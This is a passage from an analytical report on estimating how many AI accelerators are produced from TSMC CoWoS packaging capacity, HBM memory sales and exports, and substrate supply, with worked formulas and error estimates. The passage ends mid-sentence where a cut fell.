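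A chip that is ready to ship may also wait for a buyer. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers who could not yet import them. A packaging count includes these chips as soon as they are made, before they appear in a count based on sales.

### How much capacity does TSMC have?

Almost every public capacity figure comes from a bank or a trade publication, and forecasters have repeatedly raised their forecasts. In August 2023, JPMorgan expected 28,000 to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023). Later estimates for that date were around 30 percent higher.

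Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026, from SemiWiki and DigiTimes, is also now lower than every forecast for that date in the table below from November 2025 or later. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast in November 2025, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025). According to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026), the Japanese bank Mizuho raised its forecast in the summer of 2026 because demand for ordinary server processors was growing along with AI.

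Forecasts for later years have weaker evidence behind them. Longport's *Morgan Stanley* relays one from Morgan Stanley. Chen (2026) reports another in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, but presents it as only market talk. The figure for 2028 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese press report.

| Date that the figure is for | Wafers per month | Who issued it, and when |
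|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | SemiWiki, in Epoch AI's data |
| End of 2024 | 28,000–30,000 | JPMorgan, August 2023, via TrendForce |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | SemiWiki, in Epoch AI's data |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | SemiWiki and TrendForce, in Epoch AI's data |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | SemiWiki and DigiTimes, in Epoch AI's data |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–130,000, up from 100,000 | Morgan Stanley, November 2025, via Deep News |
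| End of 2026 | 115,000 | JPMorgan, January 2026, via Deep News |
| 2026 | 140,000, up from 120,000 | Mizuho, July 2026, via TechNews |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | Taiwanese press, September 2026, via AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | 160,000–170,000 | Morgan Stanley, 2026, via Longport |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk, July 2026, via Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Taiwanese press, September 2026, via AsiaAI.FYI |

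Forecasts issued during 2026 for capacity at the end of that year range from 115,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, a difference of 22 percent. They differ less on the total for the year, because they all start from about the same capacity at the end of 2025. If capacity rises in a straight line from 70,000 to 115,000, the total for 2026 is 1.11 million wafers. If it rises to 140,000, the total is 1.26 million, or 14 percent more.

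TSMC's statements are too imprecise to show which forecast is best. Jun He said in August 2026 that CoWoS capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years. Three full doublings from the end of 2023 would give 116,000, close to JPMorgan's figure. According to Chang and Chao, another TSMC vice president, B.Z. Tien, expected packaging capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year through 2027. Growth of 80 percent a year from 70,000 at the end of 2025 would give about 126,000 at the end of 2026 and 227,000 at the end of 2027, well above Morgan Stanley's forecast. But Tien's rate also covers SoIC, a process for stacking logic dies on top of each other, and he may have been describing an average that began before 2025.

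All the figures in the table are for TSMC alone. JPMorgan separately puts outside packaging firms, mainly ASE and Amkor, at 12,000 to 15,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Including them would raise JPMorgan's total by 10 to 13 percent. It expected Amkor to package 400,000 to 500,000 H200s in 2026, and a count of TSMC's wafers would include none of these. The research arm of the Taiwanese trade publisher DIGITIMES estimated that about 8 percent of high-end data-center accelerators in 2025 would use this kind of packaging from firms other than TSMC.

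Adding the outside firms' capacity to TSMC's can also count the same chip twice. For Nvidia's 2027 chips, JPMorgan expected TSMC to attach the dies to the interposer and ASE to mount the assembled interposer on a substrate. The figure of 12,000 to 15,000 wafers avoids this double counting because it covers only die attachment, whereas a broader figure for ASE's packaging business would also include the mounting.

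### Which errors matter most?

Growing package size is the most serious problem in estimating current or future production. An analyst who kept using Hopper's 29 packages per wafer after Nvidia had moved to Blackwell would overcount chips by 81 percent, even with the right yield.

JPMorgan's forecasts for Google's AI chips, called TPUs, show the same trend. For 2026 it expected 3.7 million TPUs and assigned 248,000 wafers to Broadcom and MediaTek, the two companies that help Google make them, or about 15 chips per wafer. For 2027 it expected 5 million TPUs from 405,000 wafers, or about 12 per wafer. Some of the wafers may be for Broadcom's other customers, and some for chips that ship a year later, so the fall in chips per wafer is only a rough guide to the change in size.

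Packages will get much larger. TSMC (2026) says it is already producing 5.5-reticle CoWoS, and a wafer has room for about nine square interposers of that area. In 2028 it plans to make 14-reticle packages with about ten large computing dies and 20 memory stacks. A wafer has room for only two or three square interposers of that size, depending on the layout. The number of accelerators could then fall while the amount of computing power rises, so a count would be of little use without specifying the design. Counts may also need a unit other than the wafer, because TSMC aims to mass-produce packages on large panels in the first half of 2029, according to Chen and Chen in *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom*.

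For a past year, when analysts know roughly which chips Nvidia made, idle capacity can matter more than package size. Chen and Chen discuss reports in August 2025 that TSMC was using only 60 percent of its CoWoS capacity. People in the supply chain thought TSMC might have expanded faster than demand, or that Nvidia and others might have temporarily cut their orders. If the reports were right, anyone who assumed full use would have overcounted by two-thirds. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers alone used 86 percent of capacity in the quarter that included August, so the two figures can't both be correct for the whole quarter.

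One possible explanation is that different lines were busy at different times. Epoch AI cites industry reports that unsold CoWoS-S stock was building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L stayed scarce. Nvidia was moving to CoWoS-L, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had described converting CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. A combined figure for all CoWoS lines would not show idle capacity in one version. Idle lines are probably less of a concern for 2026, since *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that CoWoS was still in short supply.

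The next step is to allocate the wafers among customers. Forecasts of how many Nvidia would use in 2026 range from 595,000 to 850,000. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports the lowest, a Morgan Stanley forecast from July 2025 that includes about 85,000 wafers from firms other than TSMC. JPMorgan forecast 700,000 in January 2026. The highest figure, 800,000 to 850,000, is from a DigiTimes report of Nvidia's bookings, cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*.

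Analysts can check such figures by adding up the wafers for all customers and comparing the total with TSMC's capacity. JPMorgan's 2026 figures for Broadcom, MediaTek and AMD total 338,000 wafers. Adding 800,000 for Nvidia gives 1.14 million, which exceeds the 1.11 million that JPMorgan's year-end capacity figure implies for TSMC, even without Amazon's chips. Either TSMC had more capacity than JPMorgan thought, other firms would do some of the work, or Nvidia had booked more than it would receive.

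Bookings also change. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 2U Air-Cooled MGX GB200 NVL2 Still Suffers From "Thermal Issues"* reports that Morgan Stanley found AMD had cut its order for 2025 and Nvidia had immediately taken the freed capacity. Missing such a change causes a large error in a count of AMD's chips but a much smaller one in the world total, because the wafers still become accelerators. The total changes only if the two companies fit different numbers of packages on a wafer. The error in the total is larger when the wafers are used for other products. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 because of demand for processors, which are not accelerators.

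Allocations for past years also contain errors, especially for the smaller customers. For 2024, JPMorgan assigned 70,000 wafers to Broadcom, while Epoch AI assigned 51,000 to Google's TPUs. Epoch AI suggests that JPMorgan may have included chips that Broadcom makes for other companies, such as Meta. Packaging revenue can't replace a wafer count because wafer prices differ. Epoch AI estimates that a CoWoS-L wafer costs $17,000 and a CoWoS-S wafer $12,000, so Nvidia's share of the revenue is likely larger than its share of the wafers.

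Relying on year-end figures is the smallest of these problems once the analyst has estimated capacity for the months in between. The published range for the end of 2024 extends about 7 percent either side of its midpoint, and the range for 2025 is similar. The assumed pattern of growth adds about as much uncertainty. If capacity had grown by the same percentage each month in 2024, rather than by the same number of wafers, the year's total would be about 290,000 wafers, 7 percent less than the straight-line estimate.

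An inspector with TSMC's packaging records for each product could avoid nearly all of these errors, but would still need matching records from Amkor and ASE for chips that TSMC did not package or finish.

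## How is a count worked out from high-bandwidth memory?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides a second way to count the same accelerators, using records from different companies. The main formula is again short:

units = gigabytes shipped × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per accelerator

Memory makers seldom publish how many gigabytes of HBM they sell. They report some of those sales in dollars, while packaging lines handle HBM in stacks, so most counts begin with a unit conversion.

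### Stacks, gigabytes and dollars

A stack's capacity is the number of memory dies in it multiplied by the capacity of each die. Each of the B200's eight stacks has eight dies of 3 gigabytes, for a total of 192 gigabytes. The B300, a later version of Blackwell, also has eight stacks, but each has twelve dies, which raises the total to 288 gigabytes. The industry calls the two kinds of stack 8-high and 12-high.

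| Accelerator | Working stacks | Gigabytes per stack | Gigabytes per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 | 16 | 80 |
| H200 | 6 | 24 | 141 |
| B200 | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| B300 | 8 | 36 | 288 |

The H200's stacks hold 144 gigabytes, of which Nvidia makes 141 available.

An analyst converts HBM revenue to gigabytes by dividing it by the price per gigabyte. S&P Global (2025) reported that analysts expected Micron's HBM to sell for an average of $1.49 "per unit", almost four times the price of ordinary DRAM. The unit is almost certainly a gigabit, which is common in DRAM pricing and is an eighth of a gigabyte. That would make the price about $12 per gigabyte. Anyone who took $1.49 as the price per gigabyte would overestimate the number of accelerators by a factor of eight.

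At $12 per gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack costs about $290 and the memory in a B300 about $3,450.

### From one supplier's revenue to world supply

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, but they don't consistently report how much they earn from it. Epoch AI therefore estimates each quarter's world total from one company at a time, using market shares from the research firm Counterpoint:

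world HBM revenue = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share

Micron's results for the summer of 2025 provide an example. Its HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion from June to August, according to *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. For the market share, Counterpoint put SK hynix at 64 percent and Samsung at 15 percent in the second quarter of 2025, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. That leaves about 21 percent for Micron. If Micron kept that share over the summer, world revenue was:

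$2 billion ÷ 0.21 = $9.5 billion

Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter is also $9.5 billion. The match is partly luck, because Micron's quarter ended a month before the calendar quarter. By Epoch AI's figures, the market was growing by about 20 percent per quarter. Epoch AI also relies on Micron's disclosures and Counterpoint's market-share figures, so its estimate is not an independent check.

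An error in a supplier's market share changes the estimated world total more when that share is small. If Micron's share was one point lower, at 20 percent, the total would be 5 percent higher, at $10 billion. A one-point error in SK hynix's 64 percent share would change the total by less than 2 percent. But SK hynix's HBM revenue is harder to find, because the company has described it only as a rough share of its DRAM revenue, such as 30 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth. If "40 percent" could mean anything from 38 to 42, that adds an error of 5 percent either way.

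Epoch AI picks the most informative company estimate for each quarter and compares the yearly sums with published figures for the whole market.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Sum | Micron's figure for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $18.4 billion | About $18 billion |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $9.5 billion | $11.2 billion | $35.1 billion | About $35 billion |

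Goldman Sachs's 2025 estimate of $36 billion is also close. The yearly figures constrain the total but show little about how sales were spread over the year. If Epoch AI had put $1 billion too much in the third quarter and $1 billion too little in the fourth, the total would be the same. Epoch AI is more confident in its annual totals than in its figure for any single quarter.

At $12 per gigabyte, the $9.5 billion buys about 790 million gigabytes of memory. The true price may have been higher, since Epoch AI uses $12 to $15 for HBM2E, an older generation. The next table converts the gigabytes into accelerators, assuming a packaging yield of 95 percent and, unrealistically, that all the memory went into one product.

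| If every accelerator were | At $12 per gigabyte | At $15 per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| An H100 | 9.4 million | 7.5 million |
| An H200 | 5.3 million | 4.3 million |
| A B200 | 3.9 million | 3.1 million |
| A B300 | 2.6 million | 2.1 million |

The count depends far more on which accelerator is assumed than on the price or Micron's exact market share. A revenue figure is of little use for estimating the number of accelerators without some knowledge of which ones the industry was making.

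### Why doubled sales need not mean doubled output

If packaging yield and stocks of unused memory stay the same, then:

growth in accelerators = growth in HBM revenue ÷ growth in price per gigabyte ÷ growth in gigabytes per accelerator

Suppose that in one year memory makers sell $12 billion of HBM at $12 per gigabyte, all of it for H200s. That is a billion gigabytes, enough for 7.1 million accelerators before packaging losses. The next year they sell $24 billion at the same price, all of it for B300s. That is two billion gigabytes, enough for only 6.9 million accelerators. Revenue has doubled, but the number of accelerators has fallen by 2 percent. If the price had also risen to $15 per gigabyte, the number would have fallen by 22 percent, to 5.6 million.

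The value of the HBM in Nvidia's chips also probably grew faster than the number of accelerators it made. Epoch AI estimates that this value almost tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025. Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers only doubled, to 377,000, and its output of accelerators probably rose by less than that because Blackwell packages are larger.

Memory per accelerator is still rising. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to have 1,024 gigabytes, almost as much as 13 H100s. An analyst who kept dividing total memory by the B300's 288 gigabytes would count each Rubin Ultra as more than three accelerators.

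Prices can change even faster than designs. Ordinary DRAM was an extreme case in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue from all DRAM was nearly five times that of a year earlier but the number of bits shipped had grown by only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Counterpoint found that HBM prices rose far less than ordinary DRAM prices in the second quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三*.

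HBM prices are likely to catch up somewhat. Micron has already signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices (박, 2026, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*). Its HBM revenue could therefore jump in 2027 even if Micron ships no more HBM than in 2026. Prices also depend on the generation and on each customer's contract, so an average price may be wrong for any particular accelerator.

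Because of these price swings, HBM can no longer be treated as a fixed share of SK hynix's DRAM revenue, which was a useful shortcut. TrendForce put that revenue at $55.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Applying the 40 percent share from late 2024 would give $22 billion of HBM. The investment bank Bernstein estimates $7.6 billion, or about 14 percent, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The estimated number of accelerators would be almost three times as high with the old share as with Bernstein's figure.

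Chip companies can also store HBM before using it. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the raw materials Nvidia held for data-center chips in January 2026. That comes to about $1.4 billion, which at $12 per gigabyte would buy enough HBM for roughly 390,000 B300s. A count based on memory sales would include these accelerators before TSMC had begun to package them.

This error depends on how much the stock changes, so it is zero if Nvidia starts and ends a year with the same amount. Stocks probably grew in late 2025, and Epoch AI assigns 70 percent of Nvidia's purchases for this stock to the fourth quarter, an amount equal to about 9 percent of that quarter's world supply. It makes no such adjustment for Google or Amazon. Amazon buys HBM directly, according to Patel and colleagues, so it may have its own stock. Buyers can also stockpile for political reasons, as Chinese companies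 did before American export controls took effect in December 2024.

### HBM4 and supply in 2026

The market shares have changed quickly since the newest generation, HBM4, went on sale.

| Counterpoint's estimate of HBM revenue | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 64% | 15% | About 21% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

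As EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) points out, the last row adds up to 101 percent, presumably because of rounding. Using an old share can cause a bigger error. Dividing Samsung's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 by its 21 percent share from the quarter before would overestimate the world market by 57 percent.

Samsung began selling HBM4 in February 2026 and expected its HBM4 revenue to more than triple between the second and third quarters. 권 cites a TrendForce report that SK hynix had trouble with HBM4's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. SK hynix also moved some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM. Nvidia changed the production schedule for Rubin, which uses HBM4, and this affected how much memory Nvidia needed and when.

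Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. It estimates that revenue rose 33 percent at Samsung and 11 percent at SK hynix from the previous quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix. In Counterpoint's figures for the second quarter, SK hynix's share was one and a half times Samsung's.

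The disagreement has a large effect on the world total. Dividing Bernstein's second-quarter figures by Counterpoint's shares gives $19.8 billion starting from Samsung but $13.7 billion starting from SK hynix. An analyst who used just one supplier would not notice the problem, so the calculation is worth doing for at least two.

The estimates for the third quarter agree more closely. Bernstein's figures for the two Korean companies add up to $16.3 billion. If Micron kept its 18 percent share, the world total was about $20 billion. Counterpoint found that HBM revenue had nearly doubled in a year, and doubling Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2025 gives $19 billion.

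Even a correct total would leave the number of accelerators uncertain, because the average price of HBM in 2026 is much less clear than HBM revenue. $19.5 billion of HBM is enough for 5.4 million B300s at $12 per gigabyte, or 3.6 million at $18.

Forecasters expect Samsung's share to keep growing. Counterpoint predicts that Samsung will be the largest HBM supplier in 2027, and the Swiss bank UBS forecasts that it will ship 41 percent of HBM bits, compared with SK hynix's 39 percent. These shares of bits can't replace revenue shares in the formula, because a company that sells more of the expensive HBM4 will have a larger share of revenue than of bits.

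### Can physical records avoid the price problem?

The best physical record would be the number of stacks each memory maker ships, because stacks per accelerator change much more slowly than gigabytes do. From the H100 to the B300, memory per accelerator rose by 260 percent, but the number of stacks rose by only 60 percent, from five to eight. The B200 and the B300 both have eight, so an inspector who knew how many stacks Nvidia had received for these two products could count the accelerators without knowing how many were B300s.

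Outside estimates of this unpublished number are rare, but SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about seven million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024. To compare this estimate with its own supply figures, Epoch AI had to convert it into dollars by assuming a price and a capacity of 16 gigabytes per stack. Counting accelerators would have required the number of stacks in each one, but not their capacity.

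A count could also start from wafer capacity. According to Patel and colleagues, the industry measures HBM capacity by how many wafers its lines can fit with through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical copper connections between dies. Equipment for this step is the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Wafers for the top die in each stack do not go through this step, so TSV capacity leaves out part of each stack's memory.

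Converting wafers into stacks also requires the number of layers in each stack. Patel and colleagues give the density of SK hynix's HBM3 as 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, so a 2-gigabyte die has an area of about 100 square millimeters, and roughly 600 fit on a wafer. If 70 percent of the dies work and 99 percent of the bonds in a stack succeed, the dies from one wafer make about 48 stacks of 8 layers or 31 stacks of 12. The total memory is nearly the same either way, at about 770 or 740 gigabytes. Wafer records therefore give a better estimate of gigabytes than of stacks, but both estimates depend on yields that companies keep secret.

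Capacity can also differ from production. When SK hynix switched to ordinary DRAM in 2026, for example, its HBM output fell below what its equipment could make.

### What customs records can separate

The two largest HBM suppliers are in South Korea, which publishes detailed monthly export statistics but has no customs code for HBM. Most HBM falls under multi-chip packages (MCPs), a category for several chips combined in one package, according to 김 (2026), in *수출 하방 받치는 HBM 등 복합구조칩·SSD…11개월째 세자릿수↑*.

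South Korea's MCP exports are too large to be all HBM. They totaled $49.3 billion in 2025, while the world market for HBM was about $35 billion. If SK hynix and Samsung had four-fifths of that market, their HBM sales were about $28 billion. More than 40 percent of the exports must then have been something else, such as the packages of combined memory chips used in phones, unless customs values differ greatly from sales revenue. Some news reports still treat the whole category as HBM. For example, *6월 메모리 반도체 수출 '사상 최대' 경신 임박* (이, 2026) labels it "MCP(HBM)" and links a 51 percent monthly rise to a shortage of HBM.

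The gap was probably wider in 2026. MCP exports reached $114.2 billion from January to November, or about $31 billion per quarter. Bernstein's estimate of the Korean companies' HBM revenue in the third quarter is just over half that quarterly average. In November, MCP exports were almost triple those of a year earlier. Part of that growth may have come from higher prices for the ordinary memory in the same category.

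Bernstein breaks the export figures down by region, which helps to separate Samsung from SK hynix. Samsung completes its HBM in South Chungcheong province, while SK hynix's plants are in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. In September 2026, exports from the SK hynix regions nearly doubled from the month before, while those from South Chungcheong were 11 percent lower than in June. The regional statistics have no HBM code either, so they do not fully separate HBM from other products.

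Customs records also include weight, which does not depend on price. Bernstein divides the value of exports by their weight to look for changes in the type of memory. In September, Samsung's value per kilogram was about four times SK hynix's, which Bernstein took as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive. 권 notes that this does not mean Samsung's HBM cost four times as much. The mix of other products in each region could also affect the ratio.

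In principle, one could count stacks by weight. A stack covers about 11 by 11 millimeters, and the standard height through HBM3E is 0.72 millimeters. A block of silicon that size weighs about 0.2 grams, so a million stacks would weigh about 200 kilograms. Manufacturers use thinner dies in stacks with more layers to keep the height the same, so 8-high and 12-high stacks should weigh nearly the same. The method would need a separate code for HBM and a recorded weight that left out trays and packing. Otherwise, a small amount of heavier material could make the count far too high.

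The destination of exported MCPs also helps identify HBM. MCPs sent to Taiwan are more likely to be HBM than those sent to countries that assemble phones, because Samsung and SK hynix send HBM to TSMC for packaging. Taiwan's share of South Korean memory-chip exports rose from 6.6 percent in 2022 to 28.6 percent in 2025, according to Bank of Korea figures in *AI가 바꾼 반도체 지도…韓 반도체 수출도 중국서 대만으로 이동* (박, 2026). These HBM shipments are the main reason for the rise. *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* (Wang, 2026) describes the same shift.

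Counting only shipments to Taiwan would miss a lot of memory. Bernstein estimates that 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia, and most of those probably came from SK hynix. South Korean statistics also leave out Micron, which had 18 percent of the market in the second quarter.

Taiwan's import records can be used to check South Korea's export records, but they have similar gaps. The six-digit customs codes that both countries use put all memory chips in one category, so at that level HBM is mixed with ordinary DRAM and flash memory. Import records also leave out HBM made in Taiwan. Neither country's published totals identify the chip designer or the accelerator that will use the memory. An inspector could learn more by requesting the individual customs declarations, which normally name the sender and the recipient, and matching them with the memory makers'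 lists of stacks.

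## What do substrates add, and what do the three records show together?

Each accelerator package sits on one substrate, so an inspector with records of the substrates delivered for each product could count accelerators almost directly. Public substrate figures add little to a count because substrate makers mostly publish revenue, which includes sales of substrates for ordinary processors and network chips. Packaging and memory records together can show how many of each product there are, which neither shows alone.

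### How a substrate is built

The contacts under an interposer are too close together to connect directly to a circuit board, so the substrate spreads them over a wider area. Its core is a stiff sheet of glass cloth and resin. The substrate maker adds thin layers of insulating film to both sides, with copper wiring between the layers. The film is usually Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), which comes from a Japanese food company.

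The glass in the core has to expand very little when it gets hot, because the package bends if the substrate expands more than the silicon above it. The Japanese company Nittobo makes a low-expansion glass cloth called T-glass. In *What Does Nittobo Do?* (2026), the investment writer Sean describes how the cloth reaches a chip. Nittobo melts the glass, draws it into fibers, spins them into yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth. Laminate makers then coat the cloth in resin and press it together with copper foil, and substrate makers build on the resulting sheets.

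Two companies dominate these materials. Nittobo has about 90 percent of the T-glass market, according to TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages* (2026), and Song (2026) describes Ajinomoto as effectively a monopoly supplier of ABF for high-performance chips. More companies make the substrates themselves, including Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan.

### What the makers report

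Nittobo's *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Three Months* (2026) reports electronic materials sales of ¥14.6 billion for April to June 2026, up 30 percent from a year earlier. That figure combines T-glass with another special glass used in the large circuit boards of servers and network switches. It doesn't give the area of cloth sold. T-glass also has uses beyond accelerators. In 2019, Nittobo described it as a material for package substrates in both servers and smartphones.

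Prices also make the sales figure hard to interpret. Including sales to Nittobo's other divisions, revenue from electronic materials rose by ¥3.7 billion and profit by ¥2.9 billion, so costs rose by only about ¥0.8 billion. Selling more of the same cloth at the same price would normally have raised costs by more. Much of the growth probably came from higher prices, which Nittobo lists as one cause, or from a shift to more expensive products.

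Ibiden's results cover an even wider range of products. The company expects revenue of ¥565 billion in the year to March 2027, up 36 percent (Chiang, 2026, *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029*). Quartr's *Ibiden (4062) Q1 2027 earnings summary* lists AI servers, general-purpose servers and network switch chips as sources of demand, and Ibiden also has a ceramics business. Envalith names Intel as a major customer for general-purpose server substrates. The 36 percent therefore covers all of these products and does not measure growth in accelerators alone.

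Ibiden plans to spend ¥171.5 billion on making GPU substrates at its Ono plant, with operations starting in the year that begins in April 2030, according to Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026). If Ibiden reported that output separately, the record would be much clearer because analysts would not have to subtract substrates for ordinary processors.

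Area figures would avoid the price problem, but substrates are changing in size. A Blackwell substrate measures 70 by 76 millimeters, so a million of them cover 5,320 square meters. TrendForce reports that Rubin substrates are significantly larger and have more layers. Suppose a new substrate has 40 percent more area and 25 percent more layers of film. Film shipments could then rise by 75 percent (1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75) with no increase in the number of accelerators.

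### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, the T-glass shortage was also affecting the simpler substrates that memory chips use, according to DIGITIMES. The shortage got worse in 2026. One analyst told Tom's Hardware that suppliers had stopped giving customers delivery times. TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* relays a report that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's best cloth for the year.

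Nittobo plans to triple its fiscal 2025 capacity by the year ending in March 2029, but its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough". In November, the company raised its target to 3.6 times by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). Sean reports that cloth from a new plant in Fukushima will not ship until July 2027.

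ABF is also scarce. DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reports that the increase was due to take effect in the third quarter of 2026. In August, Song reported that Ajinomoto had decided to prioritize AI and other high-end products. *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and large cloud companies have reserved ABF substrate capacity through 2028.

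A shortage across the whole substrate market doesn't necessarily limit accelerators. Counterpoint Research expected a 20 percent gap between supply and demand. Suppose customers want 125 units of substrate and makers can supply only 100, a 20 percent shortfall. If accelerators need 50 units and are supplied first, they get all 50, and the other customers get 50 instead of the 75 they wanted. Ajinomoto's decision makes this kind of outcome more likely.

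Manufacturers can also look for substitutes for T-glass. Bilal Hachemi, an analyst at Yole Group, told Tom's Hardware that T-glass is hard to replace, especially in the cores of AI chip substrates. However, the American company ACCM is expanding production of substrate materials that need no T-glass, according to Evertiq's *ACCM expands US capacity for AI substrate materials* (2026). If accelerators start using such materials, T-glass supply will no longer set a firm upper limit on accelerator production.

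### What could an inspector learn from a delivery list?

Substrate makers must know which design they are making, because the wiring has to match the package above it. A delivery list by part number would therefore separate accelerators from ordinary processors. An inspector could use it like this:

accelerators = (substrates delivered + opening stock − closing stock) × yield after mounting

Suppose two companies deliver 700,000 and 350,000 substrates for the B300, and stocks of unused substrates grow by 30,000 over the same period. That leaves 1,020,000 substrates that were mounted. If 98 percent of the mounted packages pass their final tests, the total is 1,020,000 × 0.98, or about a million accelerators.

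The inspector would not need packages per wafer, memory prices or the amount of memory in each chip. Yield would also matter less than in a count from interposers or memory. The substrate joins the package last, so if TSMC finds a fault before that step, it loses an interposer, logic dies and memory but no substrate.

The inspector would still need lists from every supplier of the part. If Nvidia used the same substrate for the B200 and the B300, the lists would give only the combined number for both chips. The inspector would also need to account for stocks, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's raw materials to include substrates as well as memory. Reservations and investments could help an inspector find the suppliers. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies have invested in expanding their supply chains. But reserved capacity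 does not show how many substrates a company received.

### Combining packaging and memory records

Without a delivery list, an analyst can still separate two products if they hold different amounts of memory. The B200 has 192 gigabytes and the B300 has 288. Suppose packaging records show a million working packages of the two products, and memory records show 250 million gigabytes inside them. Both of these numbers are invented. They give two equations:

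B200s + B300s = 1,000,000

(192 × B200s) + (288 × B300s) = 250,000,000

If every package were a B200, the total would be 192 million gigabytes. The other 58 million must come from the extra 96 gigabytes in each B300. Dividing 58 million by 96 gives about 604,000 B300s, which leaves 396,000 B200s.

The total of a million comes from the packaging records alone, so an error in the memory figure doesn't affect it, though it does affect the split a lot.

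| Error in the inputs | B200s | B300s | B300 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 396,000 | 604,000 | 60% |
| Memory 5% too high | 266,000 | 734,000 | 73% |
| Memory 5% too low | 526,000 | 474,000 | 47% |
| Packages 5% too high | 546,000 | 504,000 | 48% |
| Both 5% too high | 416,000 | 634,000 | 60% |
| Memory 5% too high, packages 5% too low | 116,000 | 834,000 | 88% |

A 5 percent error in memory moves the B300 share by 13 percentage points because the B200 and B300 differ by only 96 gigabytes. The average package in the example has 250 gigabytes, so a 5 percent error is 12.5 gigabytes, or 13 percent of that difference. If the two products were the H100 and the B300, which differ by 208 gigabytes, the same error would move the share by only 6 points.

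For an outside analyst, uncertainty in HBM prices can make the split almost meaningless. At $12 per gigabyte, the 250 million gigabytes would cost $3 billion. At $15, $3 billion would buy only 200 million gigabytes, and the estimate would fall from 604,000 B300s to 83,000. The method is much more useful to an inspector who can see the number of gigabytes directly.

The equations can also reveal that a record is wrong. A million of these packages must contain between 192 million and 288 million gigabytes. If the memory records showed 300 million, the solution would be 1,125,000 B300s and minus 125,000 B200s, which is impossible. Either one of the totals would be wrong, or some of the memory would be in storage or in another product.

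Counting a third product requires a third record. Suppose the million packages also include some H200s, which have six stacks each instead of eight. If every package had eight stacks, there would be 8 million stacks. If the records show only 7.8 million, the 200,000 missing stacks mean that 100,000 packages are H200s. Each H200's stacks hold 144 gigabytes in total, so the 100,000 H200s account for 14.4 million gigabytes. The remaining 235.6 million gigabytes must be in the 900,000 Blackwell packages, which means about 654,000 are B300s and 246,000 are B200s.

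An inspector who had substrate deliveries by part number might not need to solve any equations, and could use the memory total as a check. If substrate records showed 604,000 B300s and 396,000 B200s, the memory makers' deliveries should match the amount those chips need, after allowing for stocks and failed packages.

### The scarcest component sets the limit

A company can't make more accelerators than its scarcest component allows. For any component:

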